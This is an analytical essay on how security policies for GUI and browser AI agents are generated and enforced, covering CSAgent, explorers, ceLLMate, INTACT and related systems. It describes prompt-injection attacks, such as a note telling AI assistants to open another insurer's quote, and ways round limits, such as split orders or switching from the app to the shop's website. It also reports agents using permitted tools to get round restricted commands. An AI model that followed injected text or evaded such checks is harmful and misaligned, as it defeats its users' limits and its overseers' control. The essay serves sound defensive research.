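CSAgent stopped all the AndroidWorld attacks only after a round of refinement. Gong and colleagues explain that the first policies weren't comprehensive enough because the model had analysed each app only once. They don't say whether they tested the refined policies on new pairs. If they reused the same pairs, the 0% attack success rate has the same weakness as the refined AgentDojo results.

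The policies would still be refined once people were using the agent. Developers can give CSAgent a patch or a list of changes when they update an app, and it regenerates the affected policies. This addresses one of the worst problems with relying on screens, which is that a function can change without notice. CSAgent also collects logs from users who allow it, and a model suggests corrections for developers to review.

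When a rule refuses a harmless action, the user gets a prompt and can overrule the refusal, which leaves a record in those logs. But a harmful action that a rule allows appears there as an ordinary success unless the user notices and reports it. Feedback from everyday use will therefore probably loosen the policies more than it tightens them.

The policies a model generates can vary from run to run, even for the same code. Gong and colleagues had a model write policies for the same AgentDojo functions several times, with its randomness setting at zero. The policies had an average similarity of 0.76, where 1 means identical, and were more alike in structure (0.91) than in meaning (0.60). The researchers use this to argue against generating policies at run time, since two users could get different protection. But a developer who generates a static policy once also gets just one of these varying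 results, and will need to review it. The AgentDojo functions came with documentation, whereas in a GUI app without it, the model first has to find the handlers and could make mistakes there too.

### What does the safety theorem prove?

Gong and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that CSAgent never lets an unsafe function run. It begins with a definition. Take a *conditional* function *f*, the user's intent *i*, and the current values *cv* of everything the rules refer to. Then

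Safe(f, i, cv) ⇔ every rule in the policy P_f(i) holds for cv.

They also assume that the policies are complete, meaning that every such function has a policy that captures all the necessary safety conditions. The proof is by contradiction and starts from the assumption that an unsafe function has run. A *normal* function is always safe by definition, and a *dangerous* one can't run without the user's authorisation. A *conditional* function can run only if all its rules hold, in which case it is safe because the policies are complete.

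The argument is valid, but only if "safe" means "allowed by the policy". It shows that CSAgent's design enforces its own rules, as any reference monitor must. A second theorem, that CSAgent never prevents a safe operation, relies on the same definition. In the everyday sense of "safe", the experiments contradict this second theorem, because CSAgent stopped agents from completing some legitimate tasks.

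To say something about real safety, let Safe* mean what the user would regard as safe if they knew all the facts, and let *s* be the actual state of the application and everything it affects. The theorem would then need

P_f(i) holds ⇒ Safe*(f, i, s)

for every function, intent and state. This is the assumption that the missing documentation puts in doubt. Gong and colleagues themselves call fully correct and complete policies "unrealistic", and they blame incomplete policies for the attacks that succeeded on AndroidWorld.

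The proof also skips the step that makes GUIs difficult, which is matching taps to functions. It models an agent as turning a request and an environment directly into functions, but a GUI agent produces taps. A complete argument would have to show that CSAgent matches every tap to the right function, whatever is on the screen. If CSAgent picks the wrong policy for a tap, the existing proof remains valid but no longer guarantees that the user is protected.

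### Where the code runs out

The most obvious limit is access to the source code. Gong and colleagues tested open-source apps and Android's own system apps, but for most commercial apps only the developer has the source. An employer or agent company that wanted policies for someone else's app would have to start from the compiled version. That is possible in principle, since Li and colleagues collected 40,000 compiled Android apps for their study.

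Compiled code is much harder to interpret, though. Many developers obfuscate it to protect it from copying, so `submitCart` may become something like `a.a.z`, and a model loses the names it would otherwise rely on. Apps can also load more code while running. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026) lists both among the techniques that let developers hide an app's behaviour from static analysis, which examines code without running it. UI-CTX partly compensates for obfuscation by using the instructions inside each method as well as the method's name.

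Li and colleagues also examined how 20,000 of their apps connect controls to code. In 21.99% of the apps, a single handler responded to several controls and branched to decide what to do for each. These handlers had an average of 5.39 branches, and some served as many as 58 controls. If an analysis treats such a handler as one unit, a "Help" button that shares it with a "Delete account" button appears to do everything that "Delete account" does. The policy writer then has to restrict both or neither. A language model reading the source might separate the branches correctly, but a standard call graph doesn't separate them.

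Another problem is the amount of code that an app's developer didn't write. In 88.4% of the sampled apps, third-party libraries and development kits accounted for more than 30% of function calls. If a call graph follows all of these calls, the one line that places an order will be hard to find among the encryption and networking code. UI-CTX summarises the library code so that the developer's own logic remains visible.

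Some connections are missing even from complete source code. *APEX* (2025), which describes a test-input generator for Android apps, calls identifying event handlers "not a trivial task", partly because developers can attach them in two ways. It also points out that Android itself calls certain parts of an app, and that simple static analysis can't recover these links from the app's code. In the lamp app, the final press might only save the order and close the screen, while the code that sends the order could be in `onStop`, a method that Android calls when a screen disappears. A simple call graph for the button would end at the saved order, so the policy writer might conclude that the button is harmless. Gong and colleagues are more optimistic, and say mature tools can trace calls and data accurately when the source is available.

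Some apps download the layout of their screens from a server, which lets the company change the screens without releasing an update. Such an app may contain a single general handler that carries out whatever instruction the server attaches to a button. Every button then has the same call graph, which shows nothing about ordering. The company can also add a function without changing the app's code, so CSAgent has no patch from which to update its policies. Web pages displayed inside an app cause the same problems.

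Even in an ordinary app, the analysis stops at the network. The line `server.post("/orders", ...)` shows that the app sends a total and the state of the monthly box, but not what the server does with them. Only the shop's own developers could analyse both the app and the server. CSAgent's design assumes that legitimate applications are trustworthy and work as intended. This rules out a dishonest shop, but the policy writer still doesn't know what an honest shop's server does.

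The last group of limits concerns matching taps to policies. Li and colleagues warn that developers may reuse a control with the same ID on several screens, where it can do different things. UI-CTX deals with this by recording the layout as well as the control. CSAgent reads the package, class and resource ID, which may not be enough to identify a control because two ordinary buttons in the same app can share all three. A similar problem occurs in lists. If a results page shows twenty lamps, the app probably builds every "Buy now" button from one template with one ID, so CSAgent can identify the function but not which lamp the agent is buying.

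Other controls have no resource ID. Jetpack Compose, Google's recommended Android interface toolkit, doesn't provide one unless the developer asks for it, and cross-platform frameworks such as Flutter draw their own controls instead of using Android's. Gong and colleagues say their evaluation included apps written in TypeScript, which is some evidence that the model can find handlers in unfamiliar code, but it doesn't show whether CSAgent could match taps to controls in every framework.

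### The authors' reply, and later work

Gong and colleagues accept that requiring source code may hold back adoption. They compare writing complete policies to writing bug-free software, and conclude that the only practical answer is to keep refining them. They expect agent security to depend on developers, administrators and platform owners working together, as conventional security rules do, and think the automated tools make each developer's share of the work manageable. They also suggest combining CSAgent's analysis with other methods to find more controls, and plan to test the policies on large numbers of model-generated tasks and actions.

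This is a fair answer for developers who want agents to use their apps safely. It helps less with applications that agents can operate only through the screen, because somebody would have to persuade their developers to run the analysis, review 150 policies and repeat the process with each release.

In 2025, Gong and colleagues said that no earlier system for protecting agents had demonstrated automatic policy generation for GUI apps from start to finish. Whether anyone has done it independently since is hard to establish. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (October 2026) reviews several newer security systems and describes CSAgent as covering all three kinds of interface. The paper's own method requires someone to register the GUI, CLI, API and other routes to each protected effect, such as a payment, whereas CSAgent tries to discover the functions from code. The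 method then connects every registered route to a check at the point where the effect happens, and it can detect that a route is missing from the declared set.

That work also raises a difficulty for policies that belong to a single app. Gong and colleagues keep only one app's policies active at a time, and switch when the agent moves to another app. If CSAgent refuses an order in the lamp shop's app, the agent could open the shop's website in the phone's browser, where the app's rules don't apply. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* considers it essential to check every route to an operation, but difficult when an agent can use shells, APIs and graphical interfaces on the same machine. There is some evidence that agents already take such detours. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* cites a benchmark that reports agents using permitted tools as alternative routes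 after native commands were restricted.

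## Can it be recovered from manuals, exploration or recorded use?

Without source code, a policy writer can still read an application's help pages, operate it to find out what the controls do, or study records of people and agents using it.

### Help pages written for people

Many popular applications have extensive help pages, and a language model can read ordinary prose about as easily as a schema. *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2026) splits the public documentation of six programs into sections, including 2,045 for Slack and 1,870 for GIMP, an image editor. A model can process these one at a time, so how the documentation is organised matters more than the fact that it was written for people. API documentation has an entry for each function, but a help page usually covers a task, such as returning an item, which may involve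 several functions.

The pages do contain information that the screen lacks. Yoon and colleagues' system, MAGE, finds the sections relevant to a task and has a model turn them into a plan that includes button names and keyboard shortcuts. On 30 Slack tasks, MAGE raised one small agent's success rate from 26.7% to 49.3% and another's from 32.7% to 51.3%. These gains include extra training on tasks generated from the manual. On spreadsheet tasks, where the researchers separated the two, plans alone raised success from 14.5% to 25.5%, training alone made almost no difference, and the combination reached 34.0%. (Some of the benefit may come from having any plan at all. In one example, an agent that had failed after 50 steps needed seven with a plan written without the manual, and five with the manual.)

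In *DocOS*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gained much less from documentation. They gave six small agents 817 tasks in 20 applications and had them search for the official instructions first. This raised each agent's completion rate by less than one percentage point. Supplying the correct page directly added at most another 1.1 points. The best agent completed only about 17% of the tasks, so the result may reflect the agents' weakness more than the quality of the pages. One recurring error was that some agents relied on third-party blogs and tutorials, which often had incomplete instructions. This error would also affect a policy generator, and an attacker could publish such a tutorial.

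Nobody seems to have directly measured how many of an application's functions its help pages cover, so the case that they leave things out is indirect. In the lamp shop, a help article might say that customers can cancel free of charge within an hour. Neither the screen nor a function signature would show this, so help pages are a promising source on which actions can be undone. But customers can work out the "Buy again" link without an article, and support staff have little reason to describe effects that customers never notice. *VLAA-GUI* (2026) lets an agent look up "how to" instructions but reserves the search for cases where a tutorial is likely to exist, such as well-documented features.

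Help pages can also fail to match the application on the screen. Yoon and colleagues list software versions, user settings and access permissions as causes of mismatch, and their own spreadsheet manual dates from May 2021. Their tests also provide little evidence about some of the functions that matter most for security, because they left out manual sections on file sharing and on operations involving other applications when they generated training tasks.

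Even a complete article doesn't identify the control it describes in a form that a monitor can check. DOMSteer, the system in *Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026), partly solves this by combining a summary of online documentation with a list of the controls on the live page. Building this takes three to five minutes per interface. If no article mentions a control, its label is still the only description available, and the list covers only the current page.

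### How an explorer maps an application

An explorer is a program that operates an application to find out what it contains. It usually records a graph whose nodes are screens and whose edges are actions that lead from one screen to another. AutoDroid gathers knowledge about an app by running it automatically, and it found about half as many interface elements as CSAgent's code analysis. Some later explorers also use a language model to decide what to press.

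The main difficulty with exploration is the number of states. A page with 12 checkboxes has 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, even without counting the cart's contents. A shop with 10,000 products has 10,000 product pages, and links to "similar items" can keep an explorer moving between them indefinitely.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Reliable GUI Agents Under Imperfect Priors*, describe an explorer called SAGE that limits this growth. A model first divides each screen into regions. SAGE concentrates on menus and functional controls, tries only a couple of entries in a list of similar items, and ignores advertisements. It also merges screens that look like versions of the same page. If *P(s)* is the set of positions that controls occupy in the structure of screen *s*, SAGE merges *s* and *s′* when

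|P(s) ∩ P(s′)| / |P(s) ∪ P(s′)| ≥ τ

for a chosen threshold τ, provided that a model also judges the two screens equivalent.

After each action, SAGE tries to return to the previous screen. If it ends up on an unexpected screen, it adds that transition to the graph and replays a known route from the start, restarting the app only if there is no such route. A model then describes each transition, giving the screen before, the action and the screen after.

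These shortcuts make sense for learning to navigate but can remove information needed for a security policy. The shop's checkout page has the same controls whether or not the box for monthly delivery is ticked, so the ratio above is 1, and a model would probably judge the two screens equivalent. The graph would then have one node for both, with a single description of what "Continue" does. Ignoring advertisements causes a similar problem if a banner for a free trial starts a paid subscription.

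### How much do explorers reach?

Testers with source code can count the lines that ran. *LLM-Explorer* (2025) explains that explorers usually work without it, so researchers often count *activities*, the large components from which developers build Android apps. Han and colleagues compared SAGE with four other explorers on 20 popular apps, counting both activities and distinct screens. DroidAgent and LLM-Explorer use language models, while Humanoid and DroidBot are older tools. After 600 steps, the averages per app were:

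| Explorer | Screens | Activities |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 148.1 | 28.6 |
| LLM-Explorer | 54.3 | 7.3 |
| Humanoid | 43.6 | 13.3 |
| DroidBot | 27.8 | 11.2 |
| DroidAgent | 19.1 | 7.9 |

SAGE is clearly ahead, but neither column shows how much of an app remains unseen. Activities are also a coarse unit, since SAGE found 142 screens in just two activities of the map app Amap. *GraphDroid* (2026) reports finding 50.9% more states than the best competing tool across 41 apps, but this relative gain doesn't show how much remains unseen either.

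A second test by Han and colleagues did measure coverage against a known total. They divided 289 tasks from three phone benchmarks into 428 subtasks and identified the one interface that each subtask requires. SAGE reached 74.1% of these interfaces and LLM-Explorer reached 57.2%. Even SAGE therefore missed about a quarter of the interfaces needed for fairly ordinary tasks. It probably misses a larger share of rarely used functions, and reaching an interface doesn't mean trying every control on it.

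In the 20-app comparison, the explorers started with newly installed apps, logged out where possible. Han and colleagues acknowledge that explorers largely cannot reach login states, personalised content and decisions made on a company's servers.

### When the explorer's knowledge is wrong

Han and colleagues argue that agents should treat what an explorer learns as hints that may be false. An explorer interprets controls without knowing a user's goal, so its descriptions are partly guesses. Correct descriptions also go out of date. In a comparison of old and new versions of 20 apps, only 44% of 176 tasks could still be completed in exactly the same way. In the rest, updates had added or removed steps, moved the starting point, renamed controls or introduced distractions.

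A flawed recorded route can make an agent perform worse than having no route. The researchers gave agents routes that were correct, reworded, incomplete, cluttered with irrelevant steps, wrong towards the end, or meant for another task. With ordinary training, one 8-billion-parameter model chose the right action 13.1 percentage points more often when the route was correct, but 3.7 points less often than with no route when the route went wrong towards the end.

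SAGE trains a model to decide whether to follow a route, use part of it or ignore it. After this training, the same model gained 20.4 points from correct routes and 8.2 from routes with a wrong ending. The benefit was less consistent on complete tasks. On AndroidWorld, the routes still lowered the success rates of both agents tested, by an average of 2.6 and 1.7 points, although these averages include the deliberately damaged routes.

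Recognising bad knowledge is still the weak point. On real differences between app versions, four SAGE-trained models had F1 scores of 90% or more for identifying routes they could follow, but only 59% to 66% for identifying routes they should ignore.

These errors matter more in a policy than in a hint. If a hinted route no longer matches the screen, the agent can look for another, but a monitor can't safely drop a rule just because it seems out of date.

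### Finding out what "Delete account" does

An explorer learns what a control does by using it, so it may destroy an account by pressing "Delete account". If it skips the button, the graph has no result for one of the functions that most need a rule.

Returning to the previous screen, as SAGE does, doesn't solve this, because going back from an order confirmation doesn't cancel the order. *PrecogUI* (2026) distinguishes between pressing Back or Close, restarting a task, and restoring a saved state of an emulator (a simulated device). It warns that its success with these methods doesn't mean that irreversible effects outside the device can be undone.

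Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring things exactly:

- someone must have a full record of the earlier state
- whoever wants to undo the action must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help
- no outsider may have seen the changed state or acted on it

A deleted online account generally fails the first two conditions, because most of its data is on the company's server. A sent email fails the third condition as soon as somebody reads it.

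**Test accounts** are the most practical option, and Han and colleagues used them. Losing one does little harm, and the explorer gets the real server's response. With a second account, a tester could also discover that moving a meeting sends its guests an email. But a new account lacks the years of orders, shared folders and linked services that determine what deletion would destroy. Testing a purchase still requires a working card, and a monthly subscription may look like a single purchase until the second charge. A tester may also be unable to get a spare account at a bank or tax office.

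**Snapshots** work well when everything an application changes is on the device. An explorer can save an emulator's state, delete every note in an offline notes app, record the result and restore the notes. For online services, restoring a snapshot brings back the old screen but doesn't undo changes on the server. Restoring shared data can also destroy other people's work. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a complete earlier copy of a file erased the edits someone else had made since.

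*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends snapshots to remote services by recording how to reverse each supported change. Before an agent alters a database, for example, Planarian saves the original values so it can restore them. This added only 1% to 3% to completion times in tests of system and database administration. But Planarian needs to intercept a named operation and have a way to reverse it. An explorer that had this information about every click wouldn't need to click to find out what each button did. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, finds that rollback of any sort is rare and that undoing an outside effect, such as a payment or deletion, is rarer still.

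**Mock servers** imitate the real service, so an explorer can press anything without touching a real account. They could show that a button sends a request to delete the account, but not what the real server would do, because the mock's author programmed the response. A developer's private test copy of the service would be more informative, provided it also imitates the payment company and anyone else who receives a message. There seems to be no published evaluation of mock servers as a source of agent policies.

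It takes less work to press the button but stop at the confirmation dialog. "This will permanently delete your photos" is a useful description, and a help page may add how long the user has to reverse the deletion. But the explorer can't be sure in advance that a dialog will appear, and some buttons, such as Amazon's one-click purchase button, are designed to skip it.

### Learning a policy from recorded runs

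People place orders and delete accounts every day, so recordings of ordinary use can show what these actions do without researchers having to perform risky ones themselves. The recordings also cover logged-in accounts with real histories. However, the screenshots may contain private information, which is why Han and colleagues decided not to release their recordings.

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) generates policies from recordings of agents that call named tools. During a trial period, users give the agent only legitimate tasks while AgentGuardian logs its calls. It then builds a graph of permitted sequences, with an edge from one tool to another only if the second directly followed the first in a recorded run. For example, an agent that always listed files before reading them during the trial would have to keep doing so.

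AgentGuardian also generalises from the inputs. It groups similar calls, replaces their text with patterns, and takes limits for quantities such as processing time from the recorded values. If the groups for a tool produce the rules *R*₁ to *R*ₖ, then

call allowed = sequence permitted ∧ (R₁ ∨ R₂ ∨ … ∨ Rₖ).

Without this step, a travel agent's policy would have to list every destination a user might ask about. But the patterns can easily become too loose. The paper's sample rule for reading files is meant to limit the agent to certain text files in two folders, but the rule's last alternative accepts any path without spaces, so the agent could also read `./passwords.txt`.

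Abaev and colleagues tested AgentGuardian on two applications, a research assistant and an IT support agent, building the policies for each from 60 recorded tasks. AgentGuardian caught 18 of 20 policy violations and wrongly blocked 8 of 80 legitimate runs. Four of those eight had unusually long inputs or processing times, and the other four followed sequences that differed from the recorded ones. With only 20 violations tested, the true share that AgentGuardian misses could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%.

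Some of the violations were also easy to spot. The published examples for the research assistant include malformed email addresses and a request for material from 2028. A real attacker would use a working address. The legitimate examples include a Gmail address, so an attacker with a Gmail account might fit the learned pattern.

The basic weakness of learning from use is that the records show what is normal, which may differ from what is safe. If employees routinely share confidential files through public links, a learned policy will permit it. Abaev and colleagues assume that nothing harmful happens during the trial period, but a bad habit may not look like an attack. One sample policy also restricts the agent to the hours between 07:33 and 20:25, the earliest and latest times in the log. This would block late work for no security reason.

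A policy built from recorded use can also miss rare legitimate actions. If a function appears in a fraction *p* of tasks, the chance that it never appears in *n* independent recordings is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a function used in one task out of a hundred, 60 recordings would miss it about 55% of the time. Closing an account or disputing a charge is probably rarer than that. More recordings help, but Abaev and colleagues suggest optionally discarding unusual inputs to keep abnormal behaviour out of the policy, and this would remove some of these rare actions again.

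Recordings can't supply the $50 limit either. If the user's past orders ranged from $12 to $44, a learned rule might stop at $44. If they once bought a $400 television, the rule might allow $400. The limit depends on what the user is willing to let an agent spend, and they may never have had to decide that.

Learning a policy from a GUI agent's recorded use also requires deciding what to record. AgentGuardian's graph connects tools that have names such as "Read a file's content", while a log of clicks contains positions and perhaps some labels. Three presses of "Continue" would look like one action repeated three times, so a rule that permitted the repetition would also permit the press that places an order.

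## Can rules be enforced on something more meaningful than clicks?

Three presses of "Continue" look alike in a log of clicks, but each sends the shop's server something different, and only the third sends an order. Two systems use information that a click log lacks. ceLLMate (Meng and colleagues) checks the network requests that clicks produce. INTACT (Iqbal) relies on what HTML allows each part of a page to do and on a record of who wrote that part.

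### From a click to a network request

A browser communicates with websites through HTTP requests, each with a method, an address and often a body containing data. Roughly speaking, the GET method fetches something and POST submits something. On GitLab, a POST request to `/-/user_settings/ssh_keys` adds an SSH key, whichever button, menu or shortcut produced the request. Whoever holds the matching private key can then act as the user. A click's effect depends on the state of the screen, but the resulting request already reflects both the click and that state.

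A monitor still has to know what each request does. ceLLMate gets this from an agent sitemap, a file in which a website lists its requests and gives each one a name. In simplified form, the entry for ordering from Amazon looks like this:

```
action:   PlaceOrder
request:  POST /checkout/p/*/spc/place-order*
value:    totalAmount, from line 4 of the order
          summary on the checkout page
```

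The website's developers, or someone else the user trusts, then write a library of policies that refer to these names. The one for the running example is:

```
policy:      purchase_amount_leq
applies to:  PlaceOrder
allow if:    totalAmount ≤ maxAmount
```

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a coffee maker on Amazon for up to $50. A language model first works out which websites the task needs. For each one, it chooses the smallest sufficient set of policies from the library and fills in their values, here `maxAmount = 50`. The model receives only the user's request and the policies, so injected text on a web page can't influence it. The user confirms the result, and the permissions stay fixed until the user changes them.

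While the agent shops, a browser extension tracks the total on the checkout page. When the browser is about to send a POST request that matches the pattern, the extension identifies it as `PlaceOrder`, compares the latest total with 50, and allows or blocks the request, all without using a model.

An agent could get around the limit by placing two $49 orders. To prevent this, ceLLMate can count the requests that match an action and pass the count to the policy, which can then allow one order and refuse the next. But this would also refuse a $10 order after a $20 one, so a user with a $50 budget would probably prefer a running total.

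ceLLMate doesn't escape the screen entirely, either. Meng and colleagues say that it never relies on the interface to interpret an action, which is true of recognising `PlaceOrder`. But the amount comes from the fourth line of a list on the page. If Amazon added a line for gift wrapping above it and hadn't given the total a permanent identifier, the monitor could apply the right rule to the wrong number.

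### What the tests cover

Meng and colleagues tested the choice of policies on 209 tasks for shopping, travel and code-sharing sites. Three models from 2025 each chose exactly the right policies in at least 94% of the tasks in every category. Some policies, like the one above, also need values. For the shopping tasks, the results were:

| Model | Right policies (149 tasks) | Right policies and values (32 tasks) |
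|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.3% | 81.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.3% | 96.9% |

The last column matters more for the $50 rule, but it is based on few tasks, and the best and worst models are five tasks apart. A common error was leaving out a value the user had only implied, such as the quantity when first adding a hair dryer to the cart. In a more serious error, a user wanted to put a sofa costing less than $300 on a wishlist, and the model chose a policy for adding items to the shopping cart. The confirmation dialog gives the user a chance to catch this.

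The tasks were also unusually clear. Meng and colleagues rewrote vague ones to name the website naturally and include realistic limits. In ordinary use, ceLLMate grants no permissions for a request like "purchase a coffee maker", because it doesn't name a shop. The models also picked from a finished list of policies, which is much easier than writing them, so these percentages can't be compared with CSAgent's results.

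The end-to-end study is very small, with two user tasks: commenting on a GitLab issue and upvoting one. Attacks in the WASP benchmark rarely succeed against current models, so Meng and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already taken over the agent. They wrote 12 scripts, one for each of the benchmark's GitLab attacks, that directly attempted actions such as deleting a project or registering the attacker's SSH key. ceLLMate blocked all 12.

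Assuming a fully hijacked agent is suitably harsh. However, every script needed an action that the policy for commenting or upvoting didn't allow, so the study mainly confirms that the enforcement code works. It doesn't cover an attacker who has the agent paste a secret into a permitted comment. Meng and colleagues left out WASP's Reddit attacks because most of them likewise used a legitimate action to post harmful text. The study also used scripts in place of an agent, so it doesn't measure how often an agent could finish its own work under these policies. It didn't include a purchase either, so it didn't test the $50 rule end to end.

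ceLLMate slows browsing modestly. A series of 11 page visits on GitLab took 13.93 seconds without it, 14.94 with a sitemap of 100 entries (7.25% longer) and 16.02 with 300 entries (15% longer). An agent's model usually takes far longer than that to choose its actions.

### Somebody still has to write the sitemap

Of the three tasks that a policy requires, ceLLMate mostly solves recognising. Whoever writes the sitemap has to list the functions, and people also write the policies from which the model chooses. Meng and colleagues compare the effort of writing a sitemap to writing API documentation, which graphical applications lack.

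They wrote the GitLab sitemap by hand, and it covers 51 functions. GitLab is open source and uses Rails, a web framework in which a table of routes connects each request to the code that handles it. They could therefore read the code for each route to find out what the request did. This is the server-side equivalent of CSAgent's search for event handlers, and it has the same main limitation, which is that it needs access to the code. They suggest building automatic sitemap generators for popular frameworks but haven't built one.

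An outsider could instead record the requests while using the site. Like any other exploration, this would reveal only the functions they had tried. Some requests would also be hard to interpret. For example, the lamp shop's form sends its data to `/checkout/step3` rather than to an address with a helpful name like `place-order`.

Meng and colleagues say that a sitemap must include every security-relevant action. If it is incomplete or incorrect, ceLLMate "falls back to the status quo". ceLLMate still refuses requests to unrelated websites, but this fallback implies that it allows unlisted requests to an approved site. If the sitemap covers the checkout page but omits "Buy again", the agent could reorder a $400 television despite a $50 limit.

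The ceLLMate paper argues that this adds no new risk, since the order would have gone through without ceLLMate. That holds only if users watch the agent as closely as they would have without it. A user who has just approved a dialog with a $50 limit has good reason to stop watching, and may be worse off than someone who was never offered a limit.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents COBRA, a system that uses agent sitemaps in a proxy, a program that all the agent's web traffic passes through. For a site without an approved sitemap, COBRA can only allow or refuse whole hosts. This stopped five attacks that sent the agent to another domain, but it couldn't distinguish between operations on the same host, so it would again treat the lamp and the television the same way.

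### Requests that don't identify a function

Even with a complete sitemap, a monitor can learn little from some requests. Many websites use **WebSockets**, which keep a connection open so that the browser and server can exchange messages. A shared document may send each edit this way. Meng and colleagues explain that these messages often describe small changes in a private or binary format, and they leave the problem for future work. A monitor could block the connection, but the document might then stop working. If it allows the connection, it may not be able to distinguish deleting a paragraph from correcting a comma.

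Another difficulty is that **one address can serve many functions**. Sites that use GraphQL, a common query language for web services, often send everything to a single address, so viewing the cart and placing an order could both be `POST /graphql`. Agent sitemaps can handle many such cases because their entries can also match the body of a request, which usually contains the name of the operation. In the lamp shop, the body would also include `plan=monthly` when the box for monthly delivery is ticked, and a policy could refuse that value if the sitemap described it.

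Rules are harder to enforce on free text. Suppose the lamp shop adds a chat assistant that can take orders. "When do you open?" and "Send me the television" would both go to `/chat` and differ only in wording, so a rule that compares numbers or fixed values couldn't tell them apart. COBRA had a similar limit in two attacks, where the agent sent the authorised request but its text had a different meaning.

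**Desktop applications** may send no requests. When an agent overwrites a photo in an image editor, the effect stays on the computer. ceLLMate is for agents that act only within web pages, and assumes they can't open local files or change the browser's settings. A desktop email program does use the network, but its traffic doesn't pass through the browser, so a browser extension can't check it.

### What HTML shows about each element

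INTACT doesn't need a sitemap or any other help from the website because it gets its information from the page and the browser. It addresses a narrower threat than ceLLMate does, in which one party's text on a page leads the agent to misuse something else on that page.

The HTML standard defines what each type of element can do. A link can open another page and a form can submit data, but a plain heading can do neither. INTACT labels every element using 76 rules based on these definitions and adjusts the labels for context using 14 more. For example, text inside a link can be clicked because the link can. If an injected instruction causes the agent to try to click a plain heading, ordinary software rejects the step, regardless of the heading's text.

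INTACT also records which script created or changed each element. Browsers don't keep this information in a usable form. When an advertising company's script adds a button to the shop's page, the browser treats the button as the shop's own. INTACT therefore runs its own code before the page loads. This code wraps the functions that scripts use to create and change elements, and records which script makes each call.

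Iqbal ran this on the landing pages of 1,270 popular websites in September 2026. The browser's standard method attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the website itself, including most of those that accept text or submit forms. This percentage is based on INTACT's attributions, and nobody independently checked them on all the pages. INTACT was correct on all 24 purpose-built test cases, but it counts some of a company's own domains as third parties, such as the one where Sam's Club keeps its images.

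### Planning one element at a time

An ordinary agent reads the whole page at once, so text in an advertisement can affect what it does with the shop's order button. INTACT separates these decisions. It divides the page into chunks of about 1,500 characters, and a model chooses the chunk that best suits the task. The model then goes through that chunk one element at a time. For each element, it receives:

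- the user's request
- the element's own markup and text
- a log of the steps chosen so far, without any text from other elements
- a note on whether the element is inside a form

The model determines whether the task needs a given element and, if so, whether to click it, type in it or select an option. Software attaches this output to the element, so the model cannot specify a different one.

One of Iqbal's examples is a page that compares insurance quotes. The user asks for insurer A's quote, but an attacker has added a note telling AI assistants to open insurer B's. A planner that read the whole page opened B's quote. INTACT's model read the note only when deciding what to do with the note itself, which can't be clicked, and the plan opened A's quote.

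In a larger test, Iqbal inserted one attack into each of 1,091 real pages and told the model to follow injected instructions, as if an attacker had already persuaded it. The whole-page planner followed 73.1% of the attacks, while 12.8% got past INTACT's planner. Those attacks could at most produce a request for consent, because INTACT asks the user before it acts on any third-party element.

Nearly all of those attacks used the attacker's own form field and button. In 101 of the 140 cases, INTACT's planner proposed clicking the attacker's "Continue" button, which looks like the next step of a form when nothing else is visible. INTACT then asks for consent, so the user has to recognise the trick, and people don't always read such requests carefully. The requests are at least rare, since INTACT would have asked for consent in 112 of the 1,091 tasks on the same pages without attacks.

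Iqbal reports that isolation disrupts 3.7% of tasks, which is probably optimistic. A language model judged whether the elements in each plan were suitable for the task, but nobody carried the plans out. The 3.7% covers the 40 tasks where the model approved only the whole-page plan. It was undecided on a third of the plans, and it rejected INTACT's plans in 10.0% of all tasks, compared with 4.9% for whole-page plans. INTACT was also slow, taking a median of 55 model calls and 83 seconds to plan a task, compared with one call and 2.5 seconds for whole-page planning. Iqbal estimates that running calls in parallel would reduce INTACT's time to 12.5 seconds.

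### Two other ways to separate a page's authors

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) hides outsiders' content from the agent behind placeholders such as "review" or "advertisement". If the agent needs to know something about a review, it queries a second, isolated model, which can reply only with a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list. An injected sentence doesn't fit any of these formats. No attack succeeded in a strengthened version of WASP, and tasks on the researchers' own test websites cost between 1.05 and 1.84 times as much as without the defence.

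The method needs some documentation, though much less than ceLLMate does. Nikolić and colleagues labelled three sites by hand and needed 15 to 30 rules per site to mark the untrusted regions. A model could also infer the regions from pages with their text removed, but on GitLab, where it did worst, it missed about 10.5% of the types of untrusted element. Such gaps matter: Iqbal notes that a single mislabelled element raised the attack success rate from 0% to 6% in one of their tests. Even perfect labels would show only where outsiders' text is, not what the shop's own buttons do.

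*Prismata* (Villa et al., 2026) needs no labels from the website. It uses a model to infer who wrote each part of a page from clues such as a "Reviews" heading, and to decide whether each control falls within the user's task, based on the control and the elements that enclose it. If the task were to buy a bow tie, the account settings would be disabled. In tests with malicious pop-ups, attack success fell from 85.5% to 0.7%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 29.9% to 26.6%.

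Disabling account settings during a shopping task is close to a rule about functions. But a model makes that decision by interpreting the page, without a description of what the control does. If the task involves buying something, the order button would also stay enabled at any price.

### A form that submits, and a form that buys

INTACT can tell from the HTML that the third "Continue" in the lamp shop is a form button that accepts a click and submits data, and from the provenance record that the shop wrote it. The shop's search button has the same properties, so they don't distinguish the two buttons. Iqbal leaves the question of whether a request amounts to a purchase to "a separate layer".

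INTACT therefore does little to enforce the $50 rule. A $400 order through the shop's own button would go ahead without a question, because INTACT asks only about third-party elements. (It would ask if the card fields came from an outside payment company, but not if the shop had the card on file.) INTACT also plans one element at a time, so the model doesn't see the total, which is in a different element, when it decides about the button. Iqbal acknowledges that the planner can't compare values across elements.

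ceLLMate has roughly the opposite strengths. It can identify an order and check the amount, given a sitemap, but it doesn't track whether injected text prompted a permitted request. A browser could use both, with ceLLMate's named actions serving as the layer that Iqbal leaves out.

### Checks in the operating system

Programs can't open files, start other programs or use the network without going through the operating system. They do this with system calls, which a monitor can intercept without any cooperation from the application. This makes it the natural place to check desktop software:

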